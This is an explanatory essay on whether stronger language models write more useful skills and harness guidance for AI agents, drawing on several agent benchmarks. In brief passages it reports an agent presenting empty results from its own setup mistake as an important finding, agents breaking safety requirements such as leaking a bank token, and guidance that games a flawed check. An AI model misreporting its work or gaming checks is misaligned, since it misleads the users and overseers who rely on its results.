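# Do more capable language models give AI agents better guidance? The evidence and how to test the claim

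## What the claim says and what would count as better guidance

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent opens files, runs commands, reads the results and picks its next action, sometimes for hours. How well it does depends partly on the model and partly on the instructions it starts with, the tools it can call and any written procedure it can consult. People used to write nearly all of that material, but language models now write a good deal of it, so anyone who builds agents has to decide which model should write it. The natural assumption is that a more capable model will reliably write better material.

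That assumption combines two claims that need separate evidence, and "reliably" can mean at least four things. A small example illustrates both problems.

### A coding agent and its written procedure

Suppose a company's website has a bug that logs in anyone who leaves the password field empty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar bug as an example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its guide to testing agents. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent combines a language model, which on its own only turns text into text, with a program that acts on the model's output. The program sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes (open this file, change this line, run the tests), and sends back the results. This repeats until the budget runs out or the model writes that it has finished.

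The harness is this surrounding software and text: prompts, tools, memory, skills and control code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything except the model, so that an agent is a model plus a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model and runs its tools, and uses "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and memory. It also notes that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. Here "harness" covers both.

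The written procedure is a text file in the company's folder on fixing login bugs. An agent that follows it writes a test that reproduces the bug before changing anything, searches for every place where the code checks a password (there is often more than one), runs the whole test suite after the fix, and confirms that the security log records the blocked attempt. Engineers call such a folder a skill, meaning a reusable written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when a task needs it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire.

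Under Agent Skills, an open standard that Anthropic originally developed, an agent starts with only the name and short description of each skill. If a description matches the task, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running bundled scripts as needed. In Anthropic's example, an agent filling in a PDF form opens the PDF skill, then a second file that covers only forms, and can run a ready-made script that lists the form's fields. Even good instructions may not help, because the agent may never open the file, may ignore much of it, or may follow it to a step that it cannot carry out.

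Guidance here means anything written to steer an agent's work, such as a skill, a plan written beforehand, advice given during a task, or an edit to the harness. The guide is the model or person that writes the guidance, and the executor is the model that receives it and does the task. In the login example, the guide could be a senior engineer, a larger model, or the same model that later fixes the bug.

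Here, "base model" means the model underneath an agent, whether or not it had further training after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the term this way when it describes a harness as turning a base model into an agent. Researchers often use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has only been through pretraining. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, use this narrower meaning and contrast such models with "instruct" models, which are trained further to follow instructions. In practice, the model underneath an agent has nearly always had some further training, since a model that only continues text would be poorly suited to following a written procedure.

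### Two readings of the claim

One reading of the claim is that using a better model as the executor makes a better agent. For example, a stronger model would fix the login bug more often with the same harness and skill.

On the other reading, a more capable guide writes guidance that helps a fixed executor more. The model that fixes the bug stays the same, and only the model that writes the procedure changes. Companies already sell products on this basis. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) recommends pairing an expensive model as advisor with a cheaper one as executor. The product's documentation, *Advisor tool*, says that choosing Claude Fable 5.2 as the advisor "maximizes the quality lift", but warns that results depend on the task.

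One can accept the first reading and doubt the second. The second has some support, since a stronger model presumably has more knowledge of login systems and should be better at working out why a recorded attempt failed. But writing guidance for another model is a different task from doing the work. A strong model may leave out a step because it would never get that step wrong itself, or it may prescribe a method that the executor can't carry out. Neither argument is based on data or shows how large the effect is, so the question needs a measurement.

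The measurement is a subtraction. Write S for the success rate, meaning the share of attempts that pass. Then:

guidance gain = S(executor, guidance) − S(executor, no guidance)

The unit is percentage points, and everything except the guidance has to stay the same. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, specify the same tasks and the same model in the same harness. The second term is the executor's base capability, its success rate on those tasks without the guidance under study. Base capability depends on the model, the harness and the tasks, so the same model can have a high one for spreadsheets and a low one for web search. When the guidance is an edit to the harness, "no guidance" means the harness before the edit. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, therefore subtract the score of a fixed starting harness.

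A gain can be negative, meaning the executor does worse with the guidance than it did alone. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this negative transfer.

Percentage points have an awkward property, which is that an agent already scoring 90 percent can gain at most 10 of them. The distance between an agent's present score and a perfect score is its headroom, and several studies divide by it:

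normalized gain = guidance gain ÷ (100 − S(executor, no guidance))

An executor that goes from 40 to 52 percent gains 12 of a possible 60 points, a normalized gain of 20 percent. One that goes from 90 to 94 percent gains only 4 points, but that is 4 of a possible 10, a normalized gain of 40 percent. Whether a study reports points or normalized gain can therefore change which executor appears to have improved more.

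The made-up numbers in this table show how one score can mix the two readings. A weaker and a stronger model each write a skill for the same set of tasks, and each skill goes to a weaker and a stronger executor.

| Success rate (guidance gain) | No guidance | Skill by the weaker guide | Skill by the stronger guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker executor | 30% | 42% (+12) | 40% (+10) |
| Stronger executor | 60% | 66% (+6) | 67% (+7) |

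Imagine a company that uses one model for both jobs. It replaces the weaker model with the stronger one, and its score goes from 42 to 67 percent. The team concludes that the new model writes much better skills. In fact the executor's base capability rose by 30 points and the guidance gain *fell*, from 12 points to 7, which is where the net rise of 25 comes from. Changing only the guide would have cost the weaker executor 2 points and earned the stronger one a single point. So in this invented case the first reading holds handsomely and the second barely holds at all, and nobody could tell from the two scores that the company saw. (In normalized terms the old and new pairings come out almost level, at 17.1 and 17.5 percent. Someone who looked only at that measure would say that the guidance had become neither better nor worse.)

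Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, likewise argue that in research on agents that improve their own harnesses, a single end-to-end score does not show whether the gain came from the model that wrote the updates or the model that used them. The remedy is to test every combination of writing model and using model. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports such a test with two models, in which each rewrites a set of skills and then works with both sets of rewrites.

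A clean comparison of guides gives them the same executor and also the same logs of earlier attempts, which guides often work from. In the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, each guide distills a skill from the logs of the model that will later use it. If one guide reads a strong agent's logs and another reads a weak agent's, a difference between their skills may come from the logs.

### Four strengths of "reliably"

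Applied to the second reading, "a more capable model reliably writes better guidance" could mean any of these:

1. Better on average. Over many executors and tasks, more capable guides produce a larger mean guidance gain. A broad comparison in which the mean gain stays level or drops as the guides get stronger would refute it.
2. Better at every step up in capability. Line the guides up from weakest to strongest, and the gain rises each time. One step at which it falls by more than chance would refute this, and so would a plateau.
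3. Better at every task difficulty. Sort the tasks from easy to hard, and the stronger guide adds more in every band. A single band in which it adds no more than the weaker guide would refute it.
4. Never harmful. The guidance gain is never below zero, for any executor or any task. One repeatable case of negative transfer would refute it.

Different people need different versions of the claim. For a firm that runs thousands of varied tasks, the claim about the average is enough. Someone deciding whether to pay for the next release needs the claim about every step, because guidance can trend upward over five models and still get worse between the two on offer. The average can also hide differences between tasks. A stronger guide that adds 20 points on medium tasks and takes away 5 on hard ones will usually look excellent overall, but it is the wrong choice for a team whose tasks are all hard.

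The version of the claim about difficulty should be judged only on difficulty bands where the executor has room to improve. Where the executor already passes every task, no guide can improve the result, and counting those tasks would refute the claim on a technicality.

Unlike the other claims, "never harmful" compares guidance with no guidance rather than one guide with another. A guide that only ever wrote "check your work" might satisfy it and still be useless. The best guide available could have the largest average gain and still make the executor fail some tasks it used to complete alone.

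A single counterexample refutes a claim about every step or every task, but an apparent counterexample may be due to chance. As Anthropic notes, a task that passed on one run may fail on the next. If guidance has no effect and the executor succeeds half the time, then with three attempts under each condition, the guided attempts will do worse than the unguided ones about 34 percent of the time by chance. A study that tries each task three times under each condition and counts the tasks on which guidance "hurt" will therefore find many of them even if the guidance was harmless.

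The same four strengths apply to the first reading, where "never harmful" means that swapping in the better model never causes failure on a task that the old model could do.

### Results, not prose

All of this judges guidance by what the executor achieves with it, but there is a serious case for judging the text instead. *SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reusable skill is supposed to serve many tasks, whereas a result on one task depends on the model, the harness and how well the skill fits that task. A failed run does not show which part of the document needs fixing, and running agents is expensive. *SkillCT* (2026) adds that some qualities of a skill may never show up in task success. *SkillEval* therefore scores the document itself, for example on whether it makes clear when to use the skill and whether it covers common failures.

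Judging skills by their text seems sensible for screening a large library. It cannot settle the present question, because the second reading of the claim is about the same dependence on the executor that makes task results awkward to use. A procedure may be clear, complete and well organized and still require something the executor cannot do, which the text alone will not reveal. Even Han and colleagues check their scores against the change in pass rate, so results remain the final measure. Huang and colleagues also showed directly that text quality and performance can differ, finding that the skill that read better in a pair often performed worse.

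When guidance is judged by results, it must not contain the answer, or the gain measures copying. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks with matching skills, therefore requires each skill to hold expertise for a class of problems and never the solution to a particular one. The result must also be the state of the world at the end, whatever the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. For the login bug, success depends on whether the site now rejects an empty password.

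Such checks can be wrong too. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked this as a failure. A poor check makes the success rate unreliable, and guidance that teaches an executor to satisfy such a check will raise the measured rate without helping users.

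## Better models as the agent itself: benchmark rank against work done

People who expect a better model to make a better agent usually argue from a pattern in test results. Models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) tend to do well on others, even when the tasks have little in common. A model that answers more physics questions correctly usually fixes more bugs too. The simplest explanation is that one general factor affects most of the scores. Psychologists use similar reasoning when they infer general intelligence from correlations between people's test results. If so, a model's overall rank roughly predicts how well it will do as an agent, even on untested work.

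Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gave this argument a mathematical form. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and looked for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. It accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. They then described each model by its position on a few such components. Model families differed only in how efficiently they turned training compute into capability. Success on a harder task followed an S-shaped curve, which for a single capability score looks like this:

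success rate ≈ σ(a + b × capability)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter *a* reflects how easy the task is, and *b* reflects how sharply success depends on capability. Ruan and his coauthors used curves of this kind to predict, from simpler tests that involved no agent, how well GPT-4 and similar models would do as agents.

The same formula suggests that such predictions should fail when two models are close in capability. In that case, *b* times the difference is almost zero, so their order depends on what the general factor leaves out, such as the harness, the kind of job, and the particular things each company trained its model to do. That remaining fifth of the variation is more than enough to reorder models that are nearly level, though it will rarely change the order of models that are far apart.

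A forecast from early 2025 gives one check on the general factor. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 older models. They then used one that predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people from its release date, and its score on an agent benchmark from that rating. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, they predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would reach 87 percent, and agents with little work put into their harness would reach 54 percent. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the best results at the time, so the higher forecast was about six points too optimistic, although Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their method was too conservative. That is a decent forecast for a year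 ahead, but it concerns the trend over time, and a method can predict the trend well yet fail to predict which of two models released in the same month makes the better agent.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known current version of the general factor, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Its analysts have found that a single number hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The overall scores also differ between publications. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, which is two points higher than Lee's figure and equal to Lee's overall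 score for Astra.

### Nineteen models in five harnesses

Testing whether benchmark rank carries over to agent work requires running many models in the same set of harnesses. The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit that develops the open-source harness OpenClaw, ran such a test, called ShellBench. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced it on November 24 with 12 models and 53,100 runs. The December edition, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), covers 19 models and 84,600 runs. The harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the open-source Pi, Hermes and OpenClaw.

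The 100 tasks are everyday errands. The team grouped more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants into clusters, and developers then built tasks around the common ones. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, many of them outdated or irrelevant. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for the evening. A saved web page lists one bistro as open, but an email says it is closed for a private party. The agent also has to name the files that settled the budget and timing. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. Of 846 attempts at this task, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they did not name the files.

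GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5 percent, and the small model GPT-6 Luna the lowest, 18.8. Over gaps this wide, rank holds up very well. None of the five best models fell below 53 percent in any harness, and none of the ten weakest rose above 44 in any. Koc and colleagues give the typical (median) spread as 47.9 points between the best and worst model within one harness, and 8.3 points between the best and worst harness for one model. The comparison flatters the models a little, because a range over 18 models will tend to be wider than a range over five harnesses, and because the 18 include some very cheap ones. (One model did not run in Hermes, so the team left it out of this comparison.)

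*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, takes a more even-handed approach by splitting the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, particular pairings of the two, and chance differences between runs. A simple version of that split, applied to the 90 ShellBench scores of those 18 models, attributes about 94 percent of the variance to the model, less than half a percent to the harness alone, and the remaining 5 or 6 percent to pairings and chance. The first reading of the claim is therefore very well supported, at least on average, for someone choosing among all the models on the market.

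The pattern changes among the leading models. Here are the pass rates for the top five and for two lower-ranked models that raise a separate problem.

| Pass rate (%) | Average | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 60.1 | 64.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 63.5 |
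| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 50.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 54.1 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 56.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.7 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 45.4 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

The top three averages lie within 1.1 points of each other, or about one task in a hundred. Which model comes first depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra leads in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw. Among the top five, the typical spread is 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. The model's share of the variance drops from 94 percent to about 19 percent, and the rest is divided almost equally between the harness and the model-harness pairings (plus chance). Koc and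 colleagues caution that they picked these five for their high scores, which guarantees that the models will look alike. The results therefore don't justify concluding that harnesses matter more for strong models in general. They still matter to a buyer who wants the best agent, since that buyer is choosing from just such a group.

The last two columns show that a model's rank also depends on how much it is set to reason before acting. Most current models have such a setting, and changing it can affect a model's score more than changing the harness does. GPT-6.2 Astra is last of the five at its lowest setting, by almost 9 points, and first at its highest. Eighteen of the 19 models did better at the highest setting than at the lowest. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, lost 4.1 points. By contrast, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) covered 21,730 attempts by 9 models on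 9 benchmarks and found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons. The models in ShellBench are about a year newer, and its tasks reward an agent for checking one more file, but neither study shows which of these differences matters. A claim that one model is better than another is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting.

GPT-6.2 Sol is the more serious problem for the claim that each step up in capability makes a better agent. It is a newer release in the same line as GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same price per token, but it did worse in all five harnesses, by 6.7 points on average. Even at the highest effort, it trails by 3.4 points. Because the tasks were the same, someone who upgraded would also have lost tasks that the old model could do. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and a model may grade its own work too generously. The team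 tried to limit such problems by having it answer short true-or-false questions, and it agreed with human annotators on 89.9 percent of a sample of them. That agreement rate does not show whether it graded its own work too generously.

Claude Opus 5.5's results raise the same doubt about the index. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the model shared first place on Epoch's index with GPT-6 Astra. On ShellBench it scored 15.5 points lower than Astra, and 11.4 points lower when both ran at their highest effort. So two models with the same general score can differ on everyday errands by more than almost any change of harness would account for.

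### How much a harness moves a fixed model

Harnesses have a small average effect in ShellBench but a large effect on some models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0 percent of attempts in Pi and 38.1 percent in Claude Code. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro passed 35.4 percent in Claude Code and 19.6 percent in Codex. Because different models do worse in different harnesses, the losses nearly cancel, and the five harness averages fall between 42.2 and 44.7 percent.

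Some of these losses look more like breakdowns than poor work. With Muse Wonder Full in Claude Code, 18.9 percent of attempts failed every requirement, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. The same model almost never failed every requirement in the other four harnesses. The published totals cannot show whether the model, the harness or the servers were at fault. The cause makes no difference to the person waiting for the file, but a fault of this kind may disappear with the next software update and is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

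Companies may tune their models and harnesses to each other. *AgencyBench*, a 2026 benchmark described in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found that proprietary models perform best in their makers' own software. ShellBench only partly supports this. All five OpenAI models had their lowest scores in Anthropic's Claude Code, but only two of the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had their highest scores in their own company's harness.

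Other studies have found larger effects. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office tasks across several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3 percent in Claude Code and 69.8 percent in Codex, while GLM-5.1, an open model, stayed between 78.1 and 79.0 percent in all four harnesses. Opus therefore led GLM-5.1 by almost 14 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 8 in Codex. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, ranged from 33.9 percent in a minimal harness to 49.6 percent in Codex. The Terminal-Bench figures are less controlled because they come from a public leaderboard to which different teams submit. Newer models still generally score higher than older ones on that leaderboard.

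The largest harness effect comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a software benchmark that kept the prompt, budget and grading the same. According to the summary in *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. If this were true of harnesses in general, it would be hard to reconcile with ShellBench. The two studies probably differ in how bad their worst harness was. The gap between best and worst depends heavily on the worst entry, and five mature, widely used products will differ less than a collection that includes a bare-bones one.

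Yao and colleagues argue in *Harness-Bench*, which tests models in several harnesses on 300 tasks, that ability should be reported for each pairing of model and harness rather than for the model alone. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, goes further and calls a model's score "not meaningful unless its harness is specified". That seems too strong when the gap between models is wide. No harness in ShellBench made GPT-6 Luna competitive with GPT-6 Astra, so the models' names alone would have been enough to predict their order every time. But specifying the harness is good advice for models within 10 or 15 points of each other. Kapoor and Stroebl similarly complained in 2025 that few evaluations compare harnesses, even though the choice of harness strongly affects both accuracy and cost. The same model can gain or lose this much from its harness, which is partly why it matters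 who writes the harness and whether a stronger model writes a better one.

### Particular jobs

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Graders check the results against the standard they would apply to an employee, and a model's score is the share of items in that standard that it meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in the October round with 65 percent.

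In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the employee standard. The test is small, with 11 tasks in the October round, so a difference of a few points between two models would mean little.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a high benchmark score may not carry over to such work because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. On Epoch's tasks, the models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that calls for judgment. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as an important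 finding about the models. Few standard benchmarks would catch a mistake like that. If the general factor comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, it can be real and still predict little about performance on the rest of a job.

The best model also changes with the field. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra comes first when every model runs at its highest effort. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also rank it first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design and biology, but call it bad at software engineering. On *SciWorkBench*, a different model led in each of three sciences. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex led in biology, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code led in chemistry and materials, and Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code led in physics with 57.2 points. In biology, Qwen3.8-Max scored 44.4, ten points behind the leader. A laboratory that chose its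 agent by the average score across the three sciences could easily pick the wrong one for its own field.

A model's rank also doesn't show how much of a job it can do as an agent. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a paying client would accept an agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animation and web apps. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index was first released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Better models did better, as the first reading predicts, though some of the rise since the first release may be due to stronger harnesses, which the testers introduced together with the new models. Even the best model still failed on about five projects out of six.

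### Doing it again, and doing it safely

A company that hands a weekly task to an agent needs it to succeed every week. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can predict its failures, and how bad those failures are. The paper concludes that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so testers have to measure reliability separately.

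ShellBench allows a partial check of the first part, because each agent tried each task three times at each setting. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of single attempts. It passed at least once in three tries on 75.1 percent of tasks, and all three times on 48.8 percent. If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been about 95 and 24 percent, so it evidently passes many tasks nearly always and fails many others nearly always. Its results were mixed on 26 percent of tasks, compared with an average of 33 percent across all combinations of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, is therefore modestly steadier than average, with a share of mixed results 7 points lower, while its pass rate is almost 20 points higher. Koc notes that some of the variation may come from the judge, which graded each run once.

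Among close models, the more accurate one can be less consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol passed more single attempts than GPT-6.2 Astra (61.4 against 58.8 percent) but passed all three attempts slightly less often (45.8 against 46.7 percent). Changing the harness can have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5.2 passed more attempts in Claude Code than in Pi (63.0 against 61.0 percent) but passed all three on fewer tasks (44.7 against 48.3 percent). On these numbers, Claude Code is the better choice for someone who needs one good result and can check it, while Pi is better for someone who needs the same result every week.

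The severity of failures is harder to measure. More than half of ShellBench's written requirements concern safety, for example that the agent must not recommend paying an invoice twice or pass on a bank token. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon have nearly the same pass rate, at 58.8 and 58.7 percent. But among attempts that met every other requirement, GPT-6.2 Astra broke a safety requirement in 4.2 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon in 13.8 percent. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, did so in 7.9 percent, a lower rate than Claude Opus 5.5's 14.2 percent. These rates are rough, since human annotators rechecked 17 safety failures reported by the judge and agreed with only 10. The requirements also do not distinguish a catastrophe from an oversight. Even so, a threefold difference between two models with nearly the same pass rate is large enough that a buyer should consider it before choosing either.

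## Skills written by people and by models

A company can change what its model reads without paying for a better model. In February 2026, Li and colleagues used SkillsBench to measure how much this helps. They ran agents with no skill, with a skill that people had vetted, and with a skill that the agent wrote for itself.

Contributors from universities and companies proposed 322 tasks, and the results cover 84 of them, across 11 domains ranging from software engineering to healthcare. By the contributors' estimates, which reviewers checked, half would take a typical specialist one to four hours and another 30 percent would take longer. Li and colleagues used test scripts, rather than a model, to determine whether each attempt passed. They tested seven combinations of model and harness (four Claude models in Claude Code, two Gemini models in Gemini CLI, and GPT-5.2 in Codex) over 7,308 runs.

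The vetted skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, from about 24 to about 41 percent. All seven combinations improved, by between 13.6 and 23.3 points. Such gains can outweigh a difference between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the seven, had a pass rate of 27.7 percent with skills, compared with 22.0 percent for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 without them. The benefit ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and the skills made results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks.

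In the self-written condition, Li and colleagues prompted the agent to write down the procedures it would need and then solve the task. The average pass rate fell by 1.3 points across five of the seven combinations; the other two used Gemini CLI, which did not support this condition. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed 30.6 percent of tasks with no skill, but with self-written skills GPT-5.2's pass rate fell by 5.6 points and Opus 4.6's rose by 1.4. In the logs, Li and colleagues saw two kinds of failure. Some procedures were too vague to help, such as advice to process the data with pandas, a Python library, without naming the functions to call. In fields such as manufacturing and finance, the models often failed to identify the need for specialist knowledge.

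The rules required a person to write each task's instructions, but required only human review for the skills. Models may therefore have written some of the vetted skills, so we can't conclude from this comparison that people write good skills and models cannot. Reviewers also ran agents with and without the skill on each candidate task, to confirm that the task was useful for measuring the effect of skills. This probably removed tasks on which a skill makes no difference, and so raised the average gain.

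### Writing before or after trying

Another objection concerns the self-written half of the comparison. The agent writes its skill before it has attempted the task or seen a test result, a condition that *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan et al., 2026) calls a "cold start". A poor result shows that models lack the knowledge in advance, but not whether they could write a good skill after some practice.

Lei and colleagues let the agents practice before testing them. Their 180 tasks form 30 families of six, and the tasks in a family share an underlying procedure. An agent first works through three tasks from a family. After each attempt, a separate model call receives a condensed log and the test results, and can write or revise a skill. The skills can no longer change once practice ends, and the agent then attempts the family's three harder tasks. One hides the need for the skill in a larger request,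 another offers a tempting shortcut, and the last requires several skills together.

On average across the ten models tested, agents that returned to the practice tasks with their finished skills scored 4.0 points higher than agents with no skills. On new tasks, they scored 2.6 points lower than agents with no skills. Skills written before any attempt lowered scores on the new tasks by the same amount, so practice gave no average benefit there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gain on the practice tasks, 13.3 points, but lost 3.4 points on the new ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on the new tasks, by 1.1 points, or one task in 90.

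Agents that could consult condensed logs of earlier attempts, but had no skills distilled from them, passed 37.6 percent of the new tasks on average, about 3 points more than agents with neither logs nor skills. Lei and colleagues infer that models lose useful detail when they turn an attempt into a procedure. Requiring the models to add scripts or reference files at each revision made the skill libraries larger but did not reliably raise success on new tasks.

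Lei and colleagues also gave agents skills that a model had drafted and people had edited. Without further revision, these skills lowered success on the new tasks by an average of 2.4 points. The editors had deliberately left gaps in them to see whether agents would fill the gaps from experience. An incomplete procedure can evidently be worse than none, so the 16.2-point gain on SkillsBench seems to reflect the value of a good skill for the right task rather than of human writing in general.

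In both of these tests, each model wrote guidance for itself, so a stronger guide always came with a stronger executor. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having six models write skills and a single executor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use all of them. Each of the 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, has several versions, such as the same court form for different people. A guide sees the instructions and one version and writes its skill, and the executor then uses that skill to try every version.

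Each guide wrote skills by four methods. In the one-pass method, it wrote the skill and stopped. With self-feedback, it tried the skill on the task, reviewed the attempt and revised the skill. With teacher feedback, it could ask questions of a teacher that had access to the human-written skill and gave hints without revealing it. With Skill Creator, it followed a structured procedure adapted from Anthropic that ended with automated checks. The executor passed 10.2 percent of the versions without a skill and 74.5 percent with the human-written skills.

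| Executor's pass rate (%) with skills by | One pass | Self-feedback | Teacher feedback | Skill Creator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.8 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 19.5 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.3 | 31.5 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 31.7 |
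| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 36.8 | 31.7 |

Every entry beats the 10.2 percent that the executor scored without a skill. The best entry, at 38.8 percent, closes about 45 percent of the gap between no skill and the human-written skills. It came from the one-pass method, in which the guide writes the skill without trying the task. The best skill that a guide revised after trying the task scored 38.0 percent, closing 43 percent of the gap. Averaged over the six guides, the one-pass and self-feedback methods differ by less than one percentage point.

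This complicates the cold-start objection. One-pass skills added about 20 points here, while the self-written skills in SkillsBench added nothing, even though the guide hadn't tried the task in either case. One possible explanation is the choice of tasks. Zhong and colleagues edited theirs until the agent failed at least half the time without a skill and succeeded at least once with the human-written one. This left a lot of room for improvement and made the human-written skills look about as good as they could. Another possible explanation is that their executor received a finished document, while the agents in SkillsBench had to write a procedure and carry it out in the same run. Neither study shows how much each difference matters.

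In each family, the smallest model wrote the least useful skills, and the largest model's skills were no more useful than the middle one's. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 changed the mean score by a tenth of a point, and moving from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro changed it by less. These results contradict the claim that every step up in capability helps. The 4-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet could also be due to chance, because scores for the same skills varied a good deal when Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the test. The 10-point gap between the two smaller Gemini models is harder to attribute to chance.

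Zhong and colleagues think the stronger models wrote guides that were too specific. One task asks for the earthquake farthest from the edge of the Pacific plate, using data files whose layout can vary. Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that fixed the column name, the filter and the map projection, all copied from the version it had seen. The skill failed on versions where those details differed. Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that tries six possible column names until one fits. This plausibly explains how a more capable model could write worse guidance, since Opus's details were correct for the version it had seen. But it is one example, and the researchers picked it to illustrate a pattern they already had in mind.

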